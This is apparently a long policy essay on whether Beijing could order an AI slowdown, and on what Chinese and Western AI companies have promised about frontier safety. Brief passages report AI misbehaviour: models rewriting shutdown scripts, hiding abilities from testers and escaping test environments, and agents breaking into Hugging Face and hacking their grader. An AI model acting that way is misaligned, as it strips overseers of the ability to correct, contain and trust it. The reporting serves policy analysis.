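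Since August 2023, a company has had to pass a security assessment and register with the CAC before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. Baidu unveiled its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until August 31, when the CAC cleared the first group of chatbots. The assessments mostly cover what a model will say. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, found that Chinese safety tests concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign tests emphasize frontier risks. The rules also exempt models that a company does not offer to the public, so they can delay a release but do not restrict training.

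The CAC has also backed down when its rules would have slowed companies too much. Its first draft required all training data to comply with the government's information controls and reflect "core socialist values". The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* reports that the requirement would have set Chinese companies back by months, and officials never put it into effect.

China's limits on travel and on sales to foreign buyers reach even companies that have moved abroad. Meta agreed at the end of 2025 to buy Manus, a Singapore-based maker of AI agents with Chinese roots. The Chinese Commerce Ministry opened an investigation in January 2026. In March officials called the two founders to Beijing and then barred them from leaving the country, according to Quartz (2026), citing Reuters. On April 27 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, prohibited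 the purchase and told everyone involved to withdraw, as BNN Bloomberg's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reports. By then, former Manus employees were already working in Meta's Singapore office. Dylan Loh, a political scientist at Singapore's Nanyang Technological University, read the decision as a signal that Beijing would act to stop talent, data and capital from leaking abroad, according to NTU's *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI firm Manus* (2026).

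Since June 2026 the Commerce Ministry has also discussed limits on foreign access to the best Chinese models in closed meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* describes options ranging from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. By late October China had new AI export controls. Concordia AI judged in *AI Safety in China* that they would not end the open release of models.

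The state also helps companies, and a company that takes the help has more to lose by refusing a government request. In January 2025 the government announced an AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan, about $8.2 billion. The industry ministry said in October 2026 that the fund had paid for a batch of projects, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). In July 2025 Shanghai offered AI companies vouchers worth 600 million yuan to spend on computing.

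Officials also tell companies which chips to buy. In September 2025 the CAC reportedly told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, so that they would buy Chinese chips instead. Earlier that year officials had reportedly encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips. The training runs kept failing, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training, and the model came out late.

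Of all these tools, control over chips and computing comes closest to what a slowdown would need, because it limits how much a company can train. The DeepSeek episode slowed a leading Chinese developer for a while, but only as a side effect of Beijing's push for independence from American suppliers. I know of no public case in which Beijing has used any of these tools because a model was becoming too capable.

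### How fast an order takes effect

The campaign against large technology companies in 2020 and 2021 is the best evidence of how quickly Chinese officials can act. In late October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, gave a speech criticizing financial regulators. His payments company, Ant Group, was about to hold the largest share offering in history up to that point. Regulators summoned him on November 2, and the Shanghai exchange suspended the offering the next day. On June 30, 2021, the ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York, apparently against the CAC's wishes. By July 4 the CAC had ordered app stores to remove Didi's app.

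Officials have been much slower in other cases:

| Decision | Started | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend Ant's share offering | Regulators summon Jack Ma, November 2, 2020 | Suspended November 3 | 1 day |
| Remove Didi's app | CAC opens a review, July 2, 2021 | Order to app stores, July 4 | 2 days |
| Fine Alibaba for abusing its market power | Investigation opens, December 24, 2020 | Fine of 18.2 billion yuan, April 10, 2021 | 3½ months |
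| Block the Manus purchase | Investigation opens, January 2026 | Ban on April 27 | Over 3 months |
| Limit exports of AI models | Talks with companies from June 2026 | New controls by late October | Up to 5 months |
| Pass a national AI law | Government's legislative plan, June 2023 | No law as of December 2026 | 3½ years so far |

The fastest decisions stopped one named company from doing one visible thing. A slowdown in AI would be a general rule about work inside data centers, and someone would have to define which training runs it covered, so it belongs nearer the bottom of the table.

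The closest precedent for a general rule is the ban on for-profit tutoring in school subjects, which the government announced in July 2021. The ban wiped out most of the value of several large companies within days. Much of the teaching then moved underground, at higher prices. Training a frontier model would be harder to hide than tutoring from officials looking for it, because it requires thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity.

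The campaign also shows that orders can lapse. Didi's app returned to the stores in January 2023. In February 2025 Xi Jinping invited Jack Ma to a meeting with leading entrepreneurs, along with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, thinks the government now wants to show that it embraces AI, partly because it worries about the crackdown's lasting effects. A similar campaign against the companies that have made China competitive in AI would harm Beijing much more than the first one seemed to at the time.

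### Where the state's reach runs out

No single ministry runs AI policy. The CAC approves chatbots, the industry ministry promotes the industry and guides its pledges, the NDRC plans investment and blocked the Manus deal, and the Commerce Ministry has led the talks on exports. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* describes how several agencies responded at once when the AI agent OpenClaw became popular in early 2026. Asia Society argues that such fragmentation helps explain why political will does not always lead to working cooperation between the two governments.

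The China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to the American and British AI testing bodies, shows how the government handles such overlaps. It started in February 2025 as a coalition of universities, state-backed laboratories and think tanks. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, creating a single new agency would have required the government to pick a winner among competing institutions. When that article was published, the association had no staff or budget of its own and mostly represented China abroad. If Beijing ordered a slowdown, it isn't obvious which office would decide whether a training run had broken the rules.

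Local governments also choose AI companies to support. In March 2025, Beijing-based Zhipu raised over a billion yuan from investors that included Hangzhou's city funds. Within weeks, a state-owned group in Zhuhai had invested another 500 million and Chengdu 300 million more. Cities compete for these companies because they bring jobs, tax revenue and prestige. A city that has invested in a laboratory would presumably be slow to report it for training too much.

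Some laboratories also depend relatively little on state money. Profits from Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for DeepSeek's growth without help from the national AI fund, so officials can't pressure the company by threatening to withdraw a subsidy. The state can still refuse to register its chatbot or stop its staff from traveling. It has also courted Liang, and Premier Li Qiang invited him to comment on a draft of the government's annual work report.

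Scarce chips also limit the state's control, though less obviously. American controls have kept the best chips out of China since October 2022, and Scientific American reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it lacked the computing capacity to meet demand. Scarcity should make computing easier for Beijing to ration at home, but it drove Moonshot to rent American chips in data centers abroad, where Chinese officials can't simply turn off the power. Scarcity also makes restraint hard for foreigners to recognize, since a laboratory that trains less may have decided to be careful or may have run out of chips.

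Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, and no order can recall the copies that people have already downloaded. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee that works under the CAC, warns in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) that users can strip the safeguards from open models and that developers cannot update every copy.

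Beijing has accepted this risk so far. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers from the open release of Kimi K3 and two other strong models that officials did not see their distribution as an unacceptable risk. According to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, China gets a hedge against American chip bans, a bigger market for Chinese chips, and influence over technical standards in poorer countries in return. The article also points to signs that Beijing may begin to treat the most dangerous open models differently. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", and warned about the pace of AI in the same speech.

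### Pledges, a framework and a law that doesn't exist yet

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). They promised to set up safety teams, test their models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about what their models can do, and support safety research. Singer finds the text strikingly similar to the promises international companies had made in Seoul that May, which Zhipu had also signed.

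The Seoul promises were built around red lines, meaning levels of danger that a company commits in advance not to cross, but the Chinese text has none. Signing it therefore doesn't commit a company to stop at any level of danger. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive while the government was trying to encourage AI.

The alliance works under the guidance of the industry ministry, so its pledges carry more weight than purely private promises would. Singer notes that in 2019 and 2020 its working groups produced recommendations and a joint pledge that became the foundation for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese pledge can therefore be an early draft of regulation. If the next pledge contained red lines, that would be a good sign that a ministry was considering them too.

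In July 2025 the alliance issued a slightly expanded version of its text, with a little more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. AI Frontiers reports that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from this second round. Its absence may mean little, because by another account the July document was a plan for future work that no company had yet had a chance to sign, and DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was carrying out the original text.

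More recent pledges cover AI agents. Concordia AI reports that thirteen companies signed the alliance's commitments on agent safety. In July 2026 Tencent, Baidu, Meituan and 28 other companies signed a pact on how agents handle personal data, according to ifeng's *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布* (2026). Neither subject has much to do with how fast companies train new models.

Individual companies have gone a bit further. According to Concordia AI, in the autumn of 2026 Zhipu released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, ByteDance set up a new safety department, and Moonshot curbed the use of Kimi for cyberattacks. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies center in Beijing, adds that Liang and Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie have begun to talk publicly about artificial general intelligence and the need for safety evaluation.

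The national safety framework contains stronger warnings than the pledges do. TC260 has updated it every year since 2024 and published version 3.0 on September 14, 2026. The preface warns that AI has started to improve itself at an accelerating rate, and that its speed and direction might exceed what people can foresee and control. The framework describes models that rewrote their shutdown scripts to keep working, hid their abilities from testers, and broke out of test environments into real outside systems. It lists threats to human survival among the risks that call for timely action.

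Yet the same framework makes promoting innovation its first priority and says regulators should leave room for trial and error. It also lists foreign export controls as a safety risk, because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software. An American negotiator who offered to talk only about dangerous models might find that China also considered American export controls an AI safety issue.

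The framework is not binding, but regulators can still use it as a yardstick when they judge a company, Wen Yuheng, a law professor, told state television in an interview reposted by 华侨网 (*新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) said the previous version might preview technical standards and possibly regulations. In August 2026, an industry vice minister said that China had written nearly 200 technical standards for AI and that several cities were organizing ethics reviews (*China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*, 2026).

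China still has no national AI law. The official legislative plans in 2025 suggested that passing one was not urgent, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law that year mentioned AI but gave developers no new binding duties, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. Scholars have published their own drafts of an AI law, including the third, from a group at Nanjing University in April 2026, and another from Zhejiang University in October.

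The government sounded more urgent on November 3, 2026. Caixin reports that Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official, told a press conference that China would speed up a basic, comprehensive AI law, along with rules on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses. She also promised safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life of an AI system. She gave no date. A law that covered the whole life of a system could regulate training, which the chatbot rules do not cover, so its scope will matter more for a slowdown than when it passes.

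### Would one order bind everyone?

A Chinese order does avoid some of the problems an American one would face. Seventeen competitors signed a joint pledge under a ministry's guidance, and no customer sued them for collusion. The government doesn't need to win a vote in a divided legislature, and a company that dislikes an order is unlikely to get a court to block it. Alibaba said it accepted its fine. If the top leadership wanted every large training run in China to stop, most of them would probably stop.

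Stopping most Chinese developers may not be enough. If China had six frontier developers with 50,000 chips each and five obeyed an order to stop, the Chinese frontier would move at the speed of the sixth, so the rival's speed, r, in the earlier formula would hardly fall. If the five rented out their idle chips, the sixth could have up to 300,000 and move faster than before. Stopping five of the six could thus leave the United States no safer, and possibly worse off.

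The most likely sixth developer is one that the state exempts. State-backed organizations already train large models. China Telecom, owned by the central government, announced in 2024 that it had trained a trillion-parameter model entirely on Chinese chips, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory both develops and tests models. Neither leads the field, and Transformer found no sign that Beijing was gathering the country's computing power into one project. Outsiders know much less about what the military is doing. The fear that a state programme would replace the companies is plausible, but so far there's little evidence for it.

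### What is a company's promise worth?

Some of the reasons to doubt Chinese companies' promises apply to companies everywhere. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause without any government asking it to. The difference in China is that officials could also make a company break a promise it wanted to keep, for example by pressing a laboratory to publish a model it would rather hold back. They could do this privately, so foreigners might never learn who made the decision.

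It doesn't follow that the promises are empty. A promise that costs the company something, and that no ministry asked for, says a good deal about the people who run it. One that repeats what a ministry already wants mostly conveys the ministry's wishes, and that is useful information too. The difficulty is to tell them apart from outside, and some future events would help:

| What outsiders might see | What it would suggest |
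|---|---|
| All the large laboratories delay their releases in the same week, with no accident to explain it | The state gave an order, and the companies' own promises added little |
| One laboratory withholds its weights for months while its Chinese rivals publish theirs | The company is restraining itself |
| A national halt begins, and a laboratory with a city's backing keeps training | One order does not bind everyone |
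| Private laboratories slow down while power use rises at state-owned data centers | The state has moved the work to its own programme |

Satellite images could help with the last of these, since Cottier and Bye used them to estimate the computing power at Huawei's site in Horinger. But the images would not show what the chips were doing, and a data center that serves chatbots to the public also uses more power every year.

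Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in stages, which would be a small test of company restraint if it were clear that Zhipu had chosen to do so freely. But the Commerce Ministry was in talks with Zhipu about limits on foreign access during the same months, so the company, the ministry, or both may have wanted the delay.

### Whose consent does a Chinese slowdown need?

Xi's consent matters most, and he doesn't seem to have given it. In May 2026 a guest on ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that the leadership was considering AI safety but had not made up its mind. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described innovation for economic growth as the leaders' immediate priority. The September framework kept that priority, though its warnings were sharper. *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, has since published a starker essay on the dangers of AI, so the leaders' views may be changing.

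In Putnam's terms, the Chinese win-set depends mainly on what this small group will accept, but many others would have to cooperate to carry out a slowdown. The CAC, the NDRC and the industry and commerce ministries would have to agree on how to define the training being limited and who would enforce the limits. Cities would have to stop protecting laboratories they had funded. The armed forces would have to accept the limits or win an exemption, which could make the slowdown ineffective.

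The companies couldn't openly refuse a slowdown, but officials would need them to explain what their training runs were for, which experiments were dangerous, and how much computing power they rented abroad. Chinese regulators depend on Chinese companies for this information much as American legislators depend on American ones. A company that thought the slowdown was a mistake could cooperate slowly or describe a forbidden training run as something else.

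A joint pledge from Chinese laboratories would therefore be a poor substitute for a commitment from Beijing. That commitment would be worth much more if it explicitly covered the state's own laboratories.

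## What have AI companies from rival states promised together?

A few Chinese companies have also made promises abroad alongside their American rivals. The clearest of these promises are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies agreed to on May 21, 2024, as Britain and South Korea opened an AI summit in Seoul. One of the companies, Zhipu, was Chinese.

### The text

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, lists all the commitments. Each company promised to assess the risks of its models before releasing them and, where appropriate, before and during training. It also promised to set thresholds, levels of risk it would find intolerable without further safeguards, and to check how close each model is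 to them. It must explain which safeguards will keep the risk below the thresholds and what it will do if they fall short. If no safeguards can keep the risk below the thresholds, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The promise companies made in Seoul has no exception for competition from rivals. American companies later added conditions about competitors to their own frameworks. The Seoul signatories left themselves some room to change, because their approaches "may evolve" as long as they publish the changes and the reasons.

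Each company chooses its own thresholds, but it should take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate. It should also share with them details that it can't publish. OpenAI would therefore share these details with the US government and Zhipu with the Chinese government, and neither government would learn much more about the other country's companies than the public does.

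The definition of frontier AI covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company whose models are seven months behind could also argue that the commitments don't apply to it yet.

### Who signed, and who published a framework

Singer reports that the organizers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit, but only Zhipu signed. In January 2025 he hoped that more would join in Paris and publish frameworks alongside Western companies. On February 7, days before the Paris summit, Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed, according to MLex (2025). That made twenty signatories, three of them Chinese.

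METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* tracks what they did next. This was the position in December 2025:

| Home | Published a framework for severe risks | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI |
| China | None | Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI |
| South Korea | Naver | Samsung |
| United Arab Emirates | G42 | Technology Innovation Institute |
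| Canada | Cohere | None |
| France | None | Mistral |

(IBM had summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.)

By the end of 2025, six of the twenty companies had published frameworks containing roughly what all twenty had promised. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve published frameworks. Nine contained capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. Only those from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had all three.

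Even that count is generous. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause by themselves. The institute campaigned for a pause in 2023, so one might expect it to be strict, but the grades in its index come from seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell in California and Yi Zeng in Beijing. They marked the safety frameworks of nine companies, using evidence up to June 2026:

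| Company | Signed the Seoul commitments | Published a framework | Grade for frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B− |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C− |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D |
| Zhipu | Yes | No | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D− |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F |

Among companies without a framework, signing made no visible difference to grades. Zhipu got the same grade as Alibaba, which hadn't signed, and Mistral did as badly as DeepSeek, which hadn't signed either. The index attributes the Chinese companies' grades largely to Chinese regulation rather than to their own leadership on safety. Mistral also missed the deadline, so the failure wasn't limited to Chinese companies.

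Law probably explains some of the American companies' better record. According to the Future of Life Institute, these companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with such a framework. The Chinese signatories face no similar law at home. But several American companies had published frameworks before SB 53 passed, so the Seoul commitments, or the habits that led to them, also had some effect.

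Two summits after Seoul, the index still included the Seoul commitments as a measure. It also tracks a G7 scheme for reporting on safety practices and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. None of the three Chinese developers in the index had submitted a report to the G7 scheme or taken a public position on the EU code. China is not a member of the G7, which may be enough to explain why they had not reported to its scheme.

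### What happened to Zhipu

Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Zhipu, now called Z.ai, in Beijing in 2019. At Seoul, its chief executive, Peng Zhang, spoke of a "crucial responsibility" to ensure AI safety, in a statement published in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024).

The Chinese government did not go as far. It had signed a declaration on AI risks at Britain's Bletchley Park summit in 2023 but did not join the statement that governments made at Seoul (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*). In a separate ministerial statement, 27 countries and the EU set out to develop shared risk thresholds. According to the law firm Freshfields, the group included the United States but not China. Zhipu had therefore promised to respect thresholds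 that its own government had not agreed to help define.

On January 15, 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department announced that it was adding Zhipu and nine related companies to the Entity List. Its stated reason was that the companies advance China's military modernization by developing and integrating advanced AI research (Federal Register, 2025). Anyone who wants to send a listed company goods, software or technology covered by American export rules needs a license. Officials review applications with a presumption of denial, so approval is highly unlikely, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs.

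Zhipu replied that the US decision to add it to the entity list lacked a factual basis. It also said it had all the core technology it needed, according to Yicai's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*. MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) predicted that the listing would damage cooperation and business confidence. MiniMax and 01.AI still signed the Seoul commitments three weeks after the listing.

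Zhipu then missed the deadline for its framework. In a company survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), it said it had an internal plan for keeping artificial general intelligence controllable but preferred not to release it because its models had not reached that level. This reason is odd because the companies at Seoul had promised to set out their plans before a dangerous model existed. A year later, Zhipu still had not published a framework.

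Meanwhile Zhipu grew, selling shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a valuation of $7 billion, according to CAISI. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had put Zhipu on the Entity List. Later that year CAISI assessed Zhipu's GLM-5.2 model. The Entity List limits what Americans can send to Zhipu but does not stop them from using its open models. The New York company Hugging Face said it had used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against the rogue OpenAI agent that broke into its systems in July.

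On August 14, 2026, Zhipu announced that its next model, GLM-5.3, had scored 84.5 percent on a test of finding security flaws, against 83.8 percent for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. On a test of turning flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent and Mythos 5 scored 78 percent. Zhipu said it would hold back the model's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, and would offer the most sensitive functions only to verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that follows Chinese AI safety, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying an open release.

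The delay is the closest thing to restraint in Zhipu's record, but it is unclear whether the Seoul commitments influenced it. Zhipu had never published its thresholds, so outsiders couldn't know whether GLM-5.3 had crossed one. Its talks with the Chinese Commerce Ministry may also have contributed to the delay.

### Did the promise count for anything?

The Seoul commitments don't cover military customers, so a company could keep every one of them and still work for an army. American officials also had no duty to go easier on a signatory. It therefore isn't quite fair to say that Washington punished the only Chinese company that had promised to be careful. The Chinese side could similarly complain about military work by the American companies in the index, since Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all dropped earlier bans on military uses and sought defense partnerships.

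Still, the case shows how little a company's promise can do when governments have not agreed to anything. Zhipu's signature had no visible effect on U.S. officials, who judged the company by its usefulness to the Chinese state. Better conduct would not easily get it off the Entity List. The Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, decide which companies are listed. They can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, so a single department could keep Zhipu on the list however good its framework was.

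Chinese executives would have learned from Zhipu's listing that signing a foreign pledge doesn't protect a company from foreign sanctions. But the listing probably doesn't explain why Zhipu published nothing, because MiniMax, 01.AI, Mistral and Inflection weren't on the list in February 2025 and also missed the deadline.

Government support at home seems to matter more for getting companies to sign in the first place. Seventeen Chinese companies, including Zhipu, signed the ministry-backed domestic pledge of December 2024, while only three have signed the Seoul text. Singer points out that China sometimes launches a domestic version of an international initiative shortly before joining it, as it did in 2023 when it launched its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before the Bletchley Park summit. So far the domestic pledge has not led many companies to sign the Seoul text.

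### What a joint pledge can do

The Seoul text is useful mainly because it gives critics something to cite. METR can list Zhipu as overdue because Zhipu promised a framework by a certain date, but it can't list DeepSeek, which made no such promise. A journalist, an investor or a ministry in Beijing can also cite the promise and ask Zhipu where its framework is.

A shared text also gives engineers and officials in both countries the same terms for tests, thresholds and safeguards. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 American and Chinese documents, from government policies to companies' papers on new models, and found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk except privacy. Some of the strongest agreement was on ordinary matters, such as telling users how a system works. That is a start, but companies that agree systems should be reliable can still disagree about how much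 help with hacking a system should give.

Contact between technical staff is harder to arrange. The Seoul signatories promised to "work toward information sharing", and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has an agreement for members to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Future of Life Institute names Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as the members taking part, all of them American. An American company that wanted to share unpublished technical methods with Zhipu might first need a license, which officials would presumably refuse. The listing thus makes it riskier to share information, one of the few useful things that a pledge between companies can encourage.

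Good practice can spread without contact between companies. Zhipu's announcement about GLM-5.3, for example, echoed the language of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's limited release of Mythos to vetted organizations.

### What it cannot do

The Seoul text does not create an inspector. Each company writes its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. It can consult outside evaluators "as appropriate" and withhold commercially sensitive details. Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to vetted organizations, while Zhipu planned to publish the weights of GLM-5.3 after two weeks of extra work. GLM-5.3 was slightly better than Mythos 5 at finding flaws, though worse at exploiting them. Yet each company could truthfully say that it had kept within its own thresholds.

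The Seoul commitments carry no penalty for companies that break them. Zhipu and Mistral have lost nothing for missing their deadline by more than a year. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, which arguably moved it away from its promise at Seoul to stop, but it could answer that the text let its approach evolve. No court or committee exists to settle such disputes. On the day of the signing, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments and said that regulation would have to accompany them.

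Above all, no government is a party to the companies' promises. If Beijing told Zhipu to break its promise, or Washington pressed OpenAI to train faster, the company could cite its Seoul commitment, but the officials would not be breaking any promise of their own. The three Chinese signatures therefore give American companies that want to slow down little evidence that Chinese development would slow with them.

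### Scientists who draw red lines

Scientists from both countries have gone further than the companies by agreeing on specific red lines for AI. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that includes American and Chinese researchers, produced a statement at Ditchley Park in England in 2023 calling for coordinated global action. A second statement, made in Beijing in March 2024, named specific red lines, including AI that copies itself without human approval and AI that deceives regulators, as Siddiqui and colleagues recount. Two months later, the companies at Seoul promised to set thresholds but didn't agree on any, although they could have used the scientists' list.

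The scientists could be specific more easily because they had less to lose. Most of them work at universities and can't stop a company's training run, so they lost no customers by agreeing to a red line. Their governments could also let them talk without conceding anything. This informal diplomacy helps show which limits experts on both sides would accept, and it produces a text that negotiators can use later. It is weak evidence of what Zhipu or OpenAI would do once a limit became expensive.

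Company heads occasionally sign such statements. In October 2025 an open letter called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Zhipu's Peng Zhang was the only chief executive to sign among the nine companies in the index. Fifteen current employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed, but none of those companies' corporate leaders did. Zhang supported a ban that would bind everyone, but he didn't commit Zhipu to stop before there is one.

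## Why do AI developers ask for international oversight?

Peng Zhang called for a ban that would bind everyone but did not promise to stop before one exists. Many AI executives take a similar position. Even a company that badly wants to slow down has good reason to ask governments to act, because a government can restrain rivals that the company can't, so this position alone doesn't show that an executive is insincere.

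### What a government can add

Suppose that, in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a law fines each company 1.5 for racing. Racing alone now brings in 2.5 instead of 4, and racing together brings in 0.5 instead of 2. Slowing down still brings in 3 if the rival does the same and 1 if it doesn't. Each company does better by slowing down whatever the other does, so both slow down and earn 3 without paying the fine. Without the law, both would race and earn 2, so both would vote for it.

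American law can't make Chinese developers slow down, and if they keep racing, an American slowdown can last only as long as the American lead. Epoch AI measured an average lead of seven months. If American companies worked at 60 percent of full speed while their rival worked at full speed, that lead would last 17.5 months and give safety researchers seven extra months. If diplomats persuaded the rival to keep to 80 percent, the lead would last 35 months and safety researchers would gain 14. Even a partial commitment from abroad could therefore double the extra time that American companies can give safety researchers before losing their lead.

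At Bonn, Schmidt privately welcomed foreign demands for a stimulus that his own office already wanted. Cautious AI companies would also welcome outside pressure to do something they favor, but no foreign government is demanding an American slowdown, so they ask Washington to arrange a slowdown. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who reasons that people have to coordinate a slowdown to survive because nobody is willing to stop alone.

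### From a nuclear-style agency to a slower frontier

OpenAI made an early request for international oversight in May 2023, when Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who then led the company, published *Governance of superintelligence*. They thought the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that inspects civilian nuclear programs. The new agency would oversee only projects above a set level of capability or computing power, and it could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. They also suggested that leading developers could agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year, which is close to what companies now call pacing.

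No such agency exists, and by 2025 OpenAI was citing the rivalry with China in its requests to the White House.

Anthropic changed its position during 2026. *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026) reports that in January Amodei called AI an existential risk but thought slowing it down was basically impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, still did not propose a slowdown. It called on Washington to tighten chip controls, stop distillation and promote exports of American AI, so that American models might be 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028. It also supported safety talks with Chinese experts.

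In June, Anthropic published its research on recursive self-improvement and said it expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. That month, Amodei wrote in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency laws and export controls were "not enough", though they had once felt like all that was possible. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he now wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models.

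The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on July 28. The signatories wrote that society "may need the option to buy time". Their one request was for the US government to support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that would allow people "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

Mowshowitz gave the number of signatories as 1,224 a day later. It was nearly 1,400 by mid-September, according to Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* An early tally compared the signatures with the number of employees that LinkedIn listed for each company:

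| Company | Share who signed | Signatories | Employees (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

The many senior signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies. Mowshowitz noticed that SpaceX's AI division was conspicuously missing.

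About a week before the letter, the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, the company that hosts many open models. Amodei gave this incident as one of two reasons for his September essay. The agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, which nobody had asked them to attack. They had sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. He worried that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm, equally misaligned, could take over the entire internet. His forecast is a guess, but he added that milder incidents had happened at other companies, including his own. His other reason was that AI progress had sped up sharply since the summer as AI systems did more of the work of building their successors.

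### Amodei's three steps

In September Amodei proposed three steps, and wrote that the world need not take them strictly in order:

| Step | What companies would do | What governments would do |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Give outside evaluators lasting access like that of employees, including to the training process | Require every frontier company to do so |
| Coordination among democracies | Agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress | Support forms of coordination that are legally difficult |
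| Global coordination | Nothing specific | Seek agreement with authoritarian governments, and find ways to check that they comply |

Anthropic took the first of these steps by itself. The second needs the cooperation of the company's competitors and at least one government, and the third needs Beijing's. So Anthropic has the least control over the measures that would gain the most time.

Companies would also have to agree on what "paced" development means. Leicht and Singer ask whether it would limit what models can do, how companies use their computing power, or how they divide resources between selling current models and building new ones. As of mid-September, they had seen little substantive engagement with Amodei's ideas from the rest of the industry. They think that if one major developer stayed out, the danger would be almost as great as before.

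In his November essay, Amodei turned part of the plan into a five-part outline for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He also described the third step more precisely, as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

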